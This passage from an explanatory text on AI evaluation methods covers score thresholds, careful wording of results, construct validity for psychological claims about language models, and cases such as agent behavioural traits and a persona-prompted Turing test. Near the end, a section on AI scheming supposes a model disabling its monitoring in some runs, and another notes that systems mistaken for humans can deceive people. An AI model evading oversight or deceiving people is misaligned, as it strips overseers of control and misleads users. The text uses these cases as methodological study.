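Scores show that raters disagreed but not what they disagreed about. Suppose one of the museum's scripts has a visitor faint and a companion ask the lighthouse keeper for help. Assistant X drops the character and gives the modern emergency number. Rater 3 scores the transcript 2, because a nineteenth-century keeper could not know the number. Rater 4 scores it 6 and comments that any good tour guide would have done the same. Both raters recognise that the assistant dropped the character, but they disagree about whether the scale should penalise this, and scoring another hundred conversations would not resolve that disagreement.

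Examples are also easy to choose selectively. The museum could avoid this by printing two conversations for each assistant, the one with the widest spread of scores and the one closest to the assistant's average score.

In very small studies, written judgements can be more informative than scores. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper on that question then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. One agent's paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both rejections.

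Each paper had its own reviewer, so readers can't tell whether the second paper was worse or its reviewer was stricter. A leave-one-rater-out check is impossible because leaving out a reviewer also leaves out a paper. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way.

Despite these problems, the reviews contain criticisms that readers can assess. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tested a few unsuccessful signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed, a specific error that other specialists could check. Kirgis and colleagues also print the reviewers' main criticisms beside those from the agents' own final reviews, which identified many of the same faults but judged them less severely.

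They also disclose disagreements among themselves. Some co-authors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, and others to poor reasoning or fixation on an early idea. The team also states that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Readers can take that into account when they read about what the agents lacked, which is more subjective than whether a paper was good enough to accept.

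### The verdict under nearby thresholds

The museum's threshold is the average that six role-players received in a pilot. Six others might have averaged somewhat more or less, so the staff should show what would have happened at nearby thresholds.

| Threshold | Assistant X | Assistant Y | Assistant Z | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Meets | Meets | Unsettled | The cheaper of X and Y |
| 5.0 (registered) | Meets | Unsettled | Does not meet | X |
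| 5.5 | Unsettled | Does not meet | Does not meet | None |

X is the only assistant that would meet any threshold from 4.84 to 5.06, to two decimal places. The choice of X therefore depends on the threshold as well as the ratings, and a reader who saw only the verdicts at 5.0 would not know that. The museum still uses the registered threshold to decide which assistant to license, even if Y is cheaper.

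The staff should also choose the nearby values before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they could pick values such as 4.9 and 5.05, which would give X the same verdict as 5.0 and make its result look more secure than it is.

### The results paragraph

The museum can now write a paragraph that its data support:

> Four actors from the museum's tours scored three assistants on twenty scripted conversations, with one run per script. On these conversations, they gave assistant X an average of 5.35 for consistency of character, which meets our threshold of 5.0. The average stayed above 5.0 whichever rater we left out (5.07 to 5.67). Assistant Y averaged 4.90, but its result is unsettled because leaving out rater 3 raises the average to 5.00. Assistant Z averaged 4.35 and does not meet the threshold. X averaged 0.45 higher than Y, with three raters scoring X higher and one scoring Y higher. Six of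 X's 80 ratings were 1 or 2, all in three conversations; Y had none. Y would also have met a threshold of 4.5, and no assistant would have met one of 5.5. We did not choose the raters at random, so these results do not show how other raters would score the assistants.

This version uses the same results but overreaches:

> Assistant X stays in character as well as a professional role-player, averaging 5.35 against a human benchmark of 5.0. Experts preferred it to assistant Y, which averaged 4.90 and did not reach human level. The finding was robust to the choice of raters.

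Every number in the second version is correct, but some of the wording is misleading. "Stays in character" includes conversations that nobody ran, and "a professional role-player" generalizes from six people in a pilot to a whole profession. "Experts" omits the number of raters and the fact that one preferred Y. "Failed" replaces the registered verdict of "unsettled" with a worse one, although Y's verdict depended on rater 3. That dependence also contradicts the last sentence, which could only be about these four raters anyway.

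### Whether description lets authors imply too much

One objection to descriptive reports is that authors can imply a general result without having to defend it. Some evidence comes from the psychology journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, whose editors banned p-values and confidence intervals in 2015. One of the editors, David Trafimow, later co-wrote the paper in which Amrhein and colleagues treat inferential statistics as descriptive.

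*Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* examined the 31 articles the journal published in 2016. Authors often described their samples accurately but claimed more in the title, abstract or conclusion. One article estimated an interaction between two factors at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with no interaction, but its title presented the effect as a fact. The review also calculated p-values for 64 effect sizes from seven articles, and half were above 0.05. Lakens (2016) made a similar complaint about articles from the previous year, though he praised some in which the ban had done no harm.

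The objection is therefore partly right. But the review did not compare these articles with earlier ones or with other journals, so it can't show that the ban made overstatement more common. Its own p-values are also questionable, as it acknowledges, because 43 of the 47 studies in the journal's research papers used convenience samples. Bringing back p-values would have given readers a warning about noise, but not a sound basis for claims about people in general.

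A more serious problem was that readers could not check the claims. For 59 of the 64 effect sizes, the articles gave only the total number of participants, so the reviewers had to assume that the groups were the same size. The museum's report avoids this problem, because anyone who doubts that X is better than Y can use the four differences in the first table to calculate the interval from −0.45 to 1.35.

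Publishing the data does not stop authors from overstating them, so the report also needs rules for its wording:

1. Name the raters, targets and items in every claim, including those in the title and abstract. Write "the four raters", not "experts".
2. Use the past tense for results. "Can", "cannot" and "tends to" cover cases that nobody tested.
3. Give the count and denominator with every percentage.
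4. Use the registered verdict labels and no synonyms for them.
5. Replace words such as "robust" and "outperforms" with the check or comparison that would justify them.
6. Next to the main result, state which wider groups it does not cover.

The three real reports all discuss their limitations, but each breaks at least one of these rules. According to the abstract of *MICROVERSE*, making revisions easier preserved "the observed drift direction". In the results, at a setting of 40, the ruthless characters gained two boundaries that protected others. They gained two at 80 and none at 150, so there was no drift direction to preserve at 150. Only eight of the 75 character histories included any revision. To follow the rules, the abstract would have to give these counts.

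Raj concludes that it is "characteristic rather than anomalous" for a smaller model in good software to beat a larger one. He compared two systems in one field, using criteria he chose so that a larger model could not win through better prose alone. His results support a narrower statement: "Nine of the ten raters scored the smaller model with its software well above GPT-5 alone on these six criteria, and one scored both near the bottom of the scale."

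Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence that today's frontier models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". Before the experiment, their co-authors' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would receive at least a weak acceptance. If each paper did have a 30% chance and the two outcomes were independent, both would still fail 49% of the time. The agents' logs and a further run with another model add evidence that these agents struggled, but only on the same two questions. A sentence that follows the rules would read, "Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote papers on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both."

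## Keep a threshold from being read as a psychological property

The museum can report that assistant X meets its threshold for consistency of character, but a visitor may repeat this as "the AI has a stable personality". Evaluators can make such misreadings less likely by naming their scores carefully. If they want to make the psychological claim themselves, they need evidence beyond a score that meets a threshold.

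### How a score becomes a trait

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model has *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. She writes 40 short stories in which someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, and asks the model where the character will look for it. The model answers 31 of the 40 questions correctly, a score of 0.78, which is above her registered threshold of 0.70.

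| Sentence in the report | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "The model answered 31 of 40 questions about characters' beliefs correctly." | Nothing beyond the observed result |
| "The model scored 0.78 for theory of mind." | Correct answers measure theory of mind |
| "The model meets the threshold for theory of mind." | A score of 0.70 is enough to count as having it |
| "The model has theory of mind." | The result holds for other stories, wordings and versions of the model |

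The evaluator probably made the first addition when she named the test, before she had any data. The name then appears on every chart, so readers seldom notice that it is a claim about what the test measures. The threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, so the evaluator would have concluded that the model lacked theory of mind at 27 correct answers and had it at 28. Finally, a summary leaves out the test conditions.

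Test conditions can decide whether a model passes a threshold. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a theory-of-mind test on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story placed an object *on* a box instead of *in* it. If passing a threshold of 0.70 meant having theory of mind, GPT-4 would have it under one wording and lack it under the other.

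### Why preregistration and larger samples do not help

Preregistration shows that the evaluator did not pick the 0.70 threshold after seeing the score. A larger sample makes the score more precise. With 31 correct answers out of 40, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.62 to 0.88, which includes the threshold. With 310 out of 400, it runs from 0.73 to 0.81, entirely above the threshold.

The longer test would show that the model's success rate on stories like these exceeds 0.70, but not why the model succeeds. If the model had only learned that characters in such stories look in the first place mentioned, it would pass the longer test even more reliably.

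*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study that used stories in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Models were asked whether the speaker knew. Llama 2 70B outperformed both people and GPT-4 by defaulting to the answer that the speaker did not know, which happened to be correct in every story. The researchers discovered this by adding stories that implied the speaker did know, whereas more of the original stories would only have confirmed the high score.

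Consistent scores don't solve the problem either. Lin compares them to the readings of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stay steady at the top of the scale and reveal little about the water. A test's observed correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to about 0.63. Higher reliability raises that limit, but the correlation can still be zero.

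### What a psychological reading needs

Psychologists had this problem long before language models, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that such a property, or *construct*, gets its meaning from a network of predicted relationships. A test of anxiety, for example, should give higher scores just before an exam and not mainly measure vocabulary. Samuel Messick later grouped the different kinds of evidence under *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

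Michael Kane's account, published in 2013, treats validity as a feature of an interpretation and not of the test itself. A questionnaire that measures anxiety in people may therefore measure something else in a language model. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach to machine learning in four steps:

1. Define the conclusion that the score should support.
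2. List the conditions under which the conclusion would follow from the score.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply these steps to ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Researchers had taken better ImageNet scores as progress in recognising images generally. When one team rebuilt the set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore keep the conclusion about which models are better, but not the one about how accurate the models are on other images.

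For psychological claims, the American testing standards distinguish five sources of evidence. Each suggests a test that evaluators can run on a language model.

| Source of evidence | Question | Test on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole construct? | List its parts, write several new items for each, and have experts look for items that resemble published tests |
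| Response processes | Does the model reach its answers in the way the name implies? | Change a detail that should alter the answer, then one that should not |
| Internal structure | Do items that should go together do so? | Include opposite statements, and check whether items group as the theory predicts |
| Relations to other variables | Does the score predict what the theory says it should? | Compare it with behaviour on a different kind of task, and with something unrelated, such as the length of answers |
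| Consequences | What happens if people act on this reading? | List the likely uses, and check whether scores repeat stereotypes about the groups in the prompts |

The studies in Lin's review show why plausible answers are not enough. Published personality questionnaires are on the web, so a model may have learned the usual answers during training. Relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had attributed to GPT models. Some models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Chatbots' answers to personality questionnaires mostly bore little relation to how users perceived the chatbots in conversations about practical tasks.

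Checks like these can also reveal an ability that a test missed. On the stories about hurtful remarks, GPT-4 gave no definite answer when asked whether the speaker knew, but it answered correctly when asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not. An evaluator who relied on the first question would have mistaken caution for a missing ability. Many of these findings concern models that developers have since replaced, so evaluators should repeat the checks rather than assume that current models fail in the same way.

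How much of this evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. Under Lin's workflow, someone who uses a model to sort survey answers mainly has to show that it sorts them accurately. Someone who describes the model itself in psychological terms needs reliable scores and all five sources of evidence. Claiming that the model works like a human mind also requires experiments on its internals, such as disabling a component to see whether the behaviour disappears.

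Comparing a model with people also requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the items relate to the construct in the same way in both groups. Without it, a headline such as "more empathetic than the average person" compares two numbers that may measure different things.

### Six "traits" of AI agents

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from behaviour instead of questionnaires. They gathered 345,667 published records of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, usually with tools. They analysed 27,803 of these records, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task.

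They calculated 318 features. Of these, 211 describe the sequence of actions, such as how often planning follows evaluation, based on labels that another model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned to each step. The other 107 describe the agent's language, such as its share of pronouns. After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, they kept the features that met three thresholds.

| Question | Threshold | Grounds | Features left |
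|---|---|---|---|
| Do two random halves of a model's runs on a task give similar averages? | 0.70 | The usual minimum for reliability in human testing | 179 |
| Do differences between models on one task recur on other tasks? | 0.30 | Such correlations rarely exceed 0.30 in research on human personality | 118 |
| What share of the remaining variation lies between models? | 0.10 | A conventional "medium" effect, and the fact that most values in these data were near zero | 79 |

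These are reasonable ways to discard noisy features, but they don't establish where a trait begins. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences on one task account for 9% of the variance on another. A value of 0.10 on the last test means that nine tenths of the remaining variation is between runs of the same model. A feature can therefore pass the tests and still be a poor guide to what an agent will do in its next run. By the averaging formula used for the diabetes study, a feature with a value of 0.10 reaches a reliability of 0.77 when evaluators average 30 runs.

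The third threshold comes partly from the data it is applied to, and it affects the result. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 would remove at least 24 of the 79 features. The removed features would include negations and all-or-none words, the two that define one of the six traits.

Those traits come from *factor analysis*, a method of looking for a few dimensions that underlie many correlated measurements. Zhao and colleagues named the dimensions afterwards.

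| Name | What a high score reflects |
|---|---|
| Planful | Many steps that the labelling model classed as planning |
| Deliberate | Many steps that it classed as reasoning |
| Talkative | Full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Remarks such as "let me check" and "Great, I can see" |
| Absolutist | Words such as "not", "never", "all" and "always" |

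"Responsible" is the most misleading name. Most readers would take it to mean that an agent is careful about the consequences of its actions, but the factor reflects polite and collaborative wording. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores highest, and Claude Opus 4.7 has one of the lowest scores. A company choosing an agent for sensitive work could badly misread that ranking. "Talkative" is also a poor name, since Zhao and colleagues explain that the factor measures the form of sentences, not their length.

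"Planful" is a better label, but the factor counts only plans that appear in the record. A model could plan at every step and still score low if its developer omits its reasoning from the published text.

The labels behind "planful" and "deliberate" are another weak point. To check them, one person labelled 56 steps from eight records. Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, corrected for chance, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model labelled 22 of the steps as planning, and the person labelled 11. Yet the share of steps labelled as planning had a stability of 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.70. GPT-OSS-120B may apply its own criterion for planning very consistently, but the stability score doesn't measure whether that criterion is right. The person could also be wrong, and 56 steps are few, so the check leaves the meaning of both factors uncertain.

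The evidence that models differ is stronger than the evidence for the trait names. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. "Planful" and "deliberate" reappeared every time with nearly the same features. "Absolutist" had no counterpart when they left out dialogue tasks, and it changed considerably when they left out software engineering tasks. The results support the statement "Across these tasks, models differed consistently in how often GPT-OSS-120B labelled their steps as planning." They give less support to the conclusion that a model's profile of traits "is a property of the model itself".

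### When two measures of a trait disagree

Zhao and colleagues also compared their factors with the models' answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality. They expected "energetic" to match extraversion, but the correlation was 0.07 (p = 0.58). "Responsible" correlated negatively with agreeableness (−0.20). They conclude that the personality a model reports is largely unrelated to how it behaves.

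That may be right, but the correlation could also be low because the questionnaire doesn't measure extraversion in a language model, or because frequent use of "Great" has little to do with extraversion. In either case, the result would not be evidence about whether models describe themselves accurately.

The correlation is also imprecise. The published p-values imply about 65 models, and with that many, a correlation of 0.07 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.31. Zhao and colleagues cite about 0.30 as typical for people, which is just inside that interval. Even this interval assumes the models are independent draws, although many come from the same developer.

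Better questions do not seem to remove the gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour. According to Zhao and colleagues, Juan Manuel Contreras (2026) found such a gap across 25 models using a questionnaire written specifically for language models, so questions that make sense only for humans are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even with such a questionnaire, researchers still need evidence of what the scores mean, and disagreement with behaviour counts against reading the scores as traits.

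### Giving "selfhood" a smaller name

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by choosing a name that claims less. Lin recommends starting with a label for the behaviour itself, such as "response-organization tendency". A label such as "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" requires an explicit argument that the behaviour plays a similar role to the human trait. Evaluators should use the human term, "conscientiousness", by itself only after showing that the test measures the same thing in people and models, which they can rarely do.

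Lin illustrates this with "LLM selfhood", which he renames *self-referential response consistency*. The example is a plan without any data. In one sample question, a user writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could refer to the physics, a metaphor or a film. The model has to choose what it would do first:

- pick one meaning and answer
- point out the ambiguity and offer several interpretations
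- ask which meaning the user intends
- answer briefly for all of them

The evaluators repeat the questions in separate sessions and in different words to check whether the answers stay consistent. They then test whether the answers change after the model reads a story that emphasises either individuals or groups. If the answers are stable, Lin would report moderate stability in the model's self-referential outputs under the tested prompts, rather than writing that the model "has a stable self-concept".

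The new name is a clear improvement, but it may still claim too much for this question. A model that always asks for clarification would score perfectly on consistency, but that score would mainly reflect how it handles ambiguous requests. "Consistency in handling ambiguous requests" would be a more accurate name, unless other questions are about the model itself. Evaluators can test a label by showing the items to a colleague who hasn't seen the label and asking what the items measure.

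Lin also advises treating comparisons between models as essentially descriptive when there are fewer than about five independent models, even if each has answered thousands of questions.

### A Turing test that depends on the prompt

People have long associated the Turing test with intelligence, so readers easily take a pass as proof of it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) reports a preregistered study in which judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Some systems received a *persona prompt*, which told them to act like a young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

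| System | Chosen as the human, with persona prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. This is good evidence about how human this combination of model and prompt seemed to these judges in short conversations.

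Jones and Bergen describe the test as one of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. If the result did measure intelligence, the persona prompt would have doubled GPT-4.5's intelligence, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, would be about as intelligent as GPT-4o. The pass still matters for anyone concerned about deception, since a system that people mistake for a human can deceive them whether or not it is intelligent. As with the Finnish test, a report that a system passed needs to include the conditions and the rule for passing.

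### The lesson from ape-language research

Researchers have over-interpreted a few striking subjects before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught sign language to small numbers of apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, some people took it as an invented name for the swan, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. After studying video recordings, he concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

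In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare ape-language research with research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit by a system of goals its developers did not intend. They argue that ape-language researchers attributed human traits to apes too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

The comparison to the ape language studies is fair as a warning about interpretation. The researchers needed to rule out simpler explanations, such as imitation, before concluding that the apes used language. Having few subjects was a smaller problem, because careful experiments on one ape could have supported claims about that ape.

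AI evaluators can do this more easily than Terrace could, because they can run the same situation hundreds of times, remove one sentence from the instructions, and check whether the behaviour continues. If a model disables its monitoring only when the prompt tells it to reach its goal at any cost, it may just be following instructions.

Disputes about the word "scheming" also need not delay precautions. Suppose a model disables its monitoring in 12 of 100 runs. A developer has good reason to restrict the model whatever the explanation, and a report that gives the count and the instructions is useful to both sides of the dispute. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, since rewriting the prompt may stop the behavior if it has one cause but not if it has another.

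### When a test can support a claim about a hidden property

Behavioural tests may still support some psychological claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that describing models in human terms is risky, but they defend tests of general capabilities. No set of benchmarks can cover every user's tasks, and a well-supported score for a general capability could help users predict whether a model will be useful for their own.

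Besides evidence that such a score generalises, Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory that explains the capability, relates it to others and gives reasons to believe in it. They also require test items that represent the behaviours the theory links to the capability. They acknowledge that the theory and the items are both difficult to provide, partly because nobody knows how far a language model's processes resemble human thought.

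Lin's review includes some encouraging results. When researchers inferred models' values from free text instead of multiple-choice answers, the values largely fitted the structure that an established psychological theory predicts. Personality tests with detailed scenarios also gave more coherent results than questionnaires. In another study, researchers measured how positively or negatively models responded to 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated at above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. Poor results on human questionnaires may therefore mean the test was unsuitable rather than that the property is absent.

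These successes mostly concern properties that evaluators can define by what a system does, such as writing positively. The case is much weaker for anxiety, which in people involves a lasting self and a body that can come to harm. A correlation of 0.85 between two sets of a model's outputs would not show that the model feels anxious.

Theory of mind falls between these cases. The evaluator with 40 stories could build a good case for a narrower property, "tracking what characters believe". The model would have to succeed when she rewords the stories, when characters' beliefs are true, and when those beliefs change during a long conversation. It should also change its answer when a single added sentence tells the character where the object went. Her theory might also predict that models with higher scores are better at explaining misunderstandings between users, which she could test. If the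 model failed only that last test, she could still claim that it tracks beliefs in stories.

### Wording that keeps score, threshold and construct apart

Until she has that evidence, the evaluator should put the score, the threshold and the construct in separate sentences:

> On 40 stories written for this test, the model answered 31 questions about characters' beliefs correctly. This meets our preregistered threshold of 28. We did not test whether the model reaches its answers by reasoning about beliefs, so the result does not show that it has theory of mind.

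The first sentence names the task rather than the construct. The second gives the threshold as a number of answers, which is harder to mistake for a psychological boundary than "the threshold for theory of mind". The third states which conclusion readers should not draw. All three belong in the abstract, because people who repeat the result may read only that.

The same approach works for the published studies.

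| Misleading wording | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most responsible model." | "The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on a factor that reflects polite and collaborative wording." |
| "GPT-4.5 has reached human intelligence." | "Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests with a persona prompt and 36% without one." |
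| "Models don't know their own personalities." | "Models' questionnaire answers had little correlation with six factors based on their actions and language." |

By the same rule, a preregistered plan should word its verdict as "meets the threshold" rather than "has the trait," because the second label commits the evaluators to a psychological claim as soon as the score is high enough. If they want a label that names the construct, the plan should also list the other tests the model must pass to receive it and the results that would rule it out.
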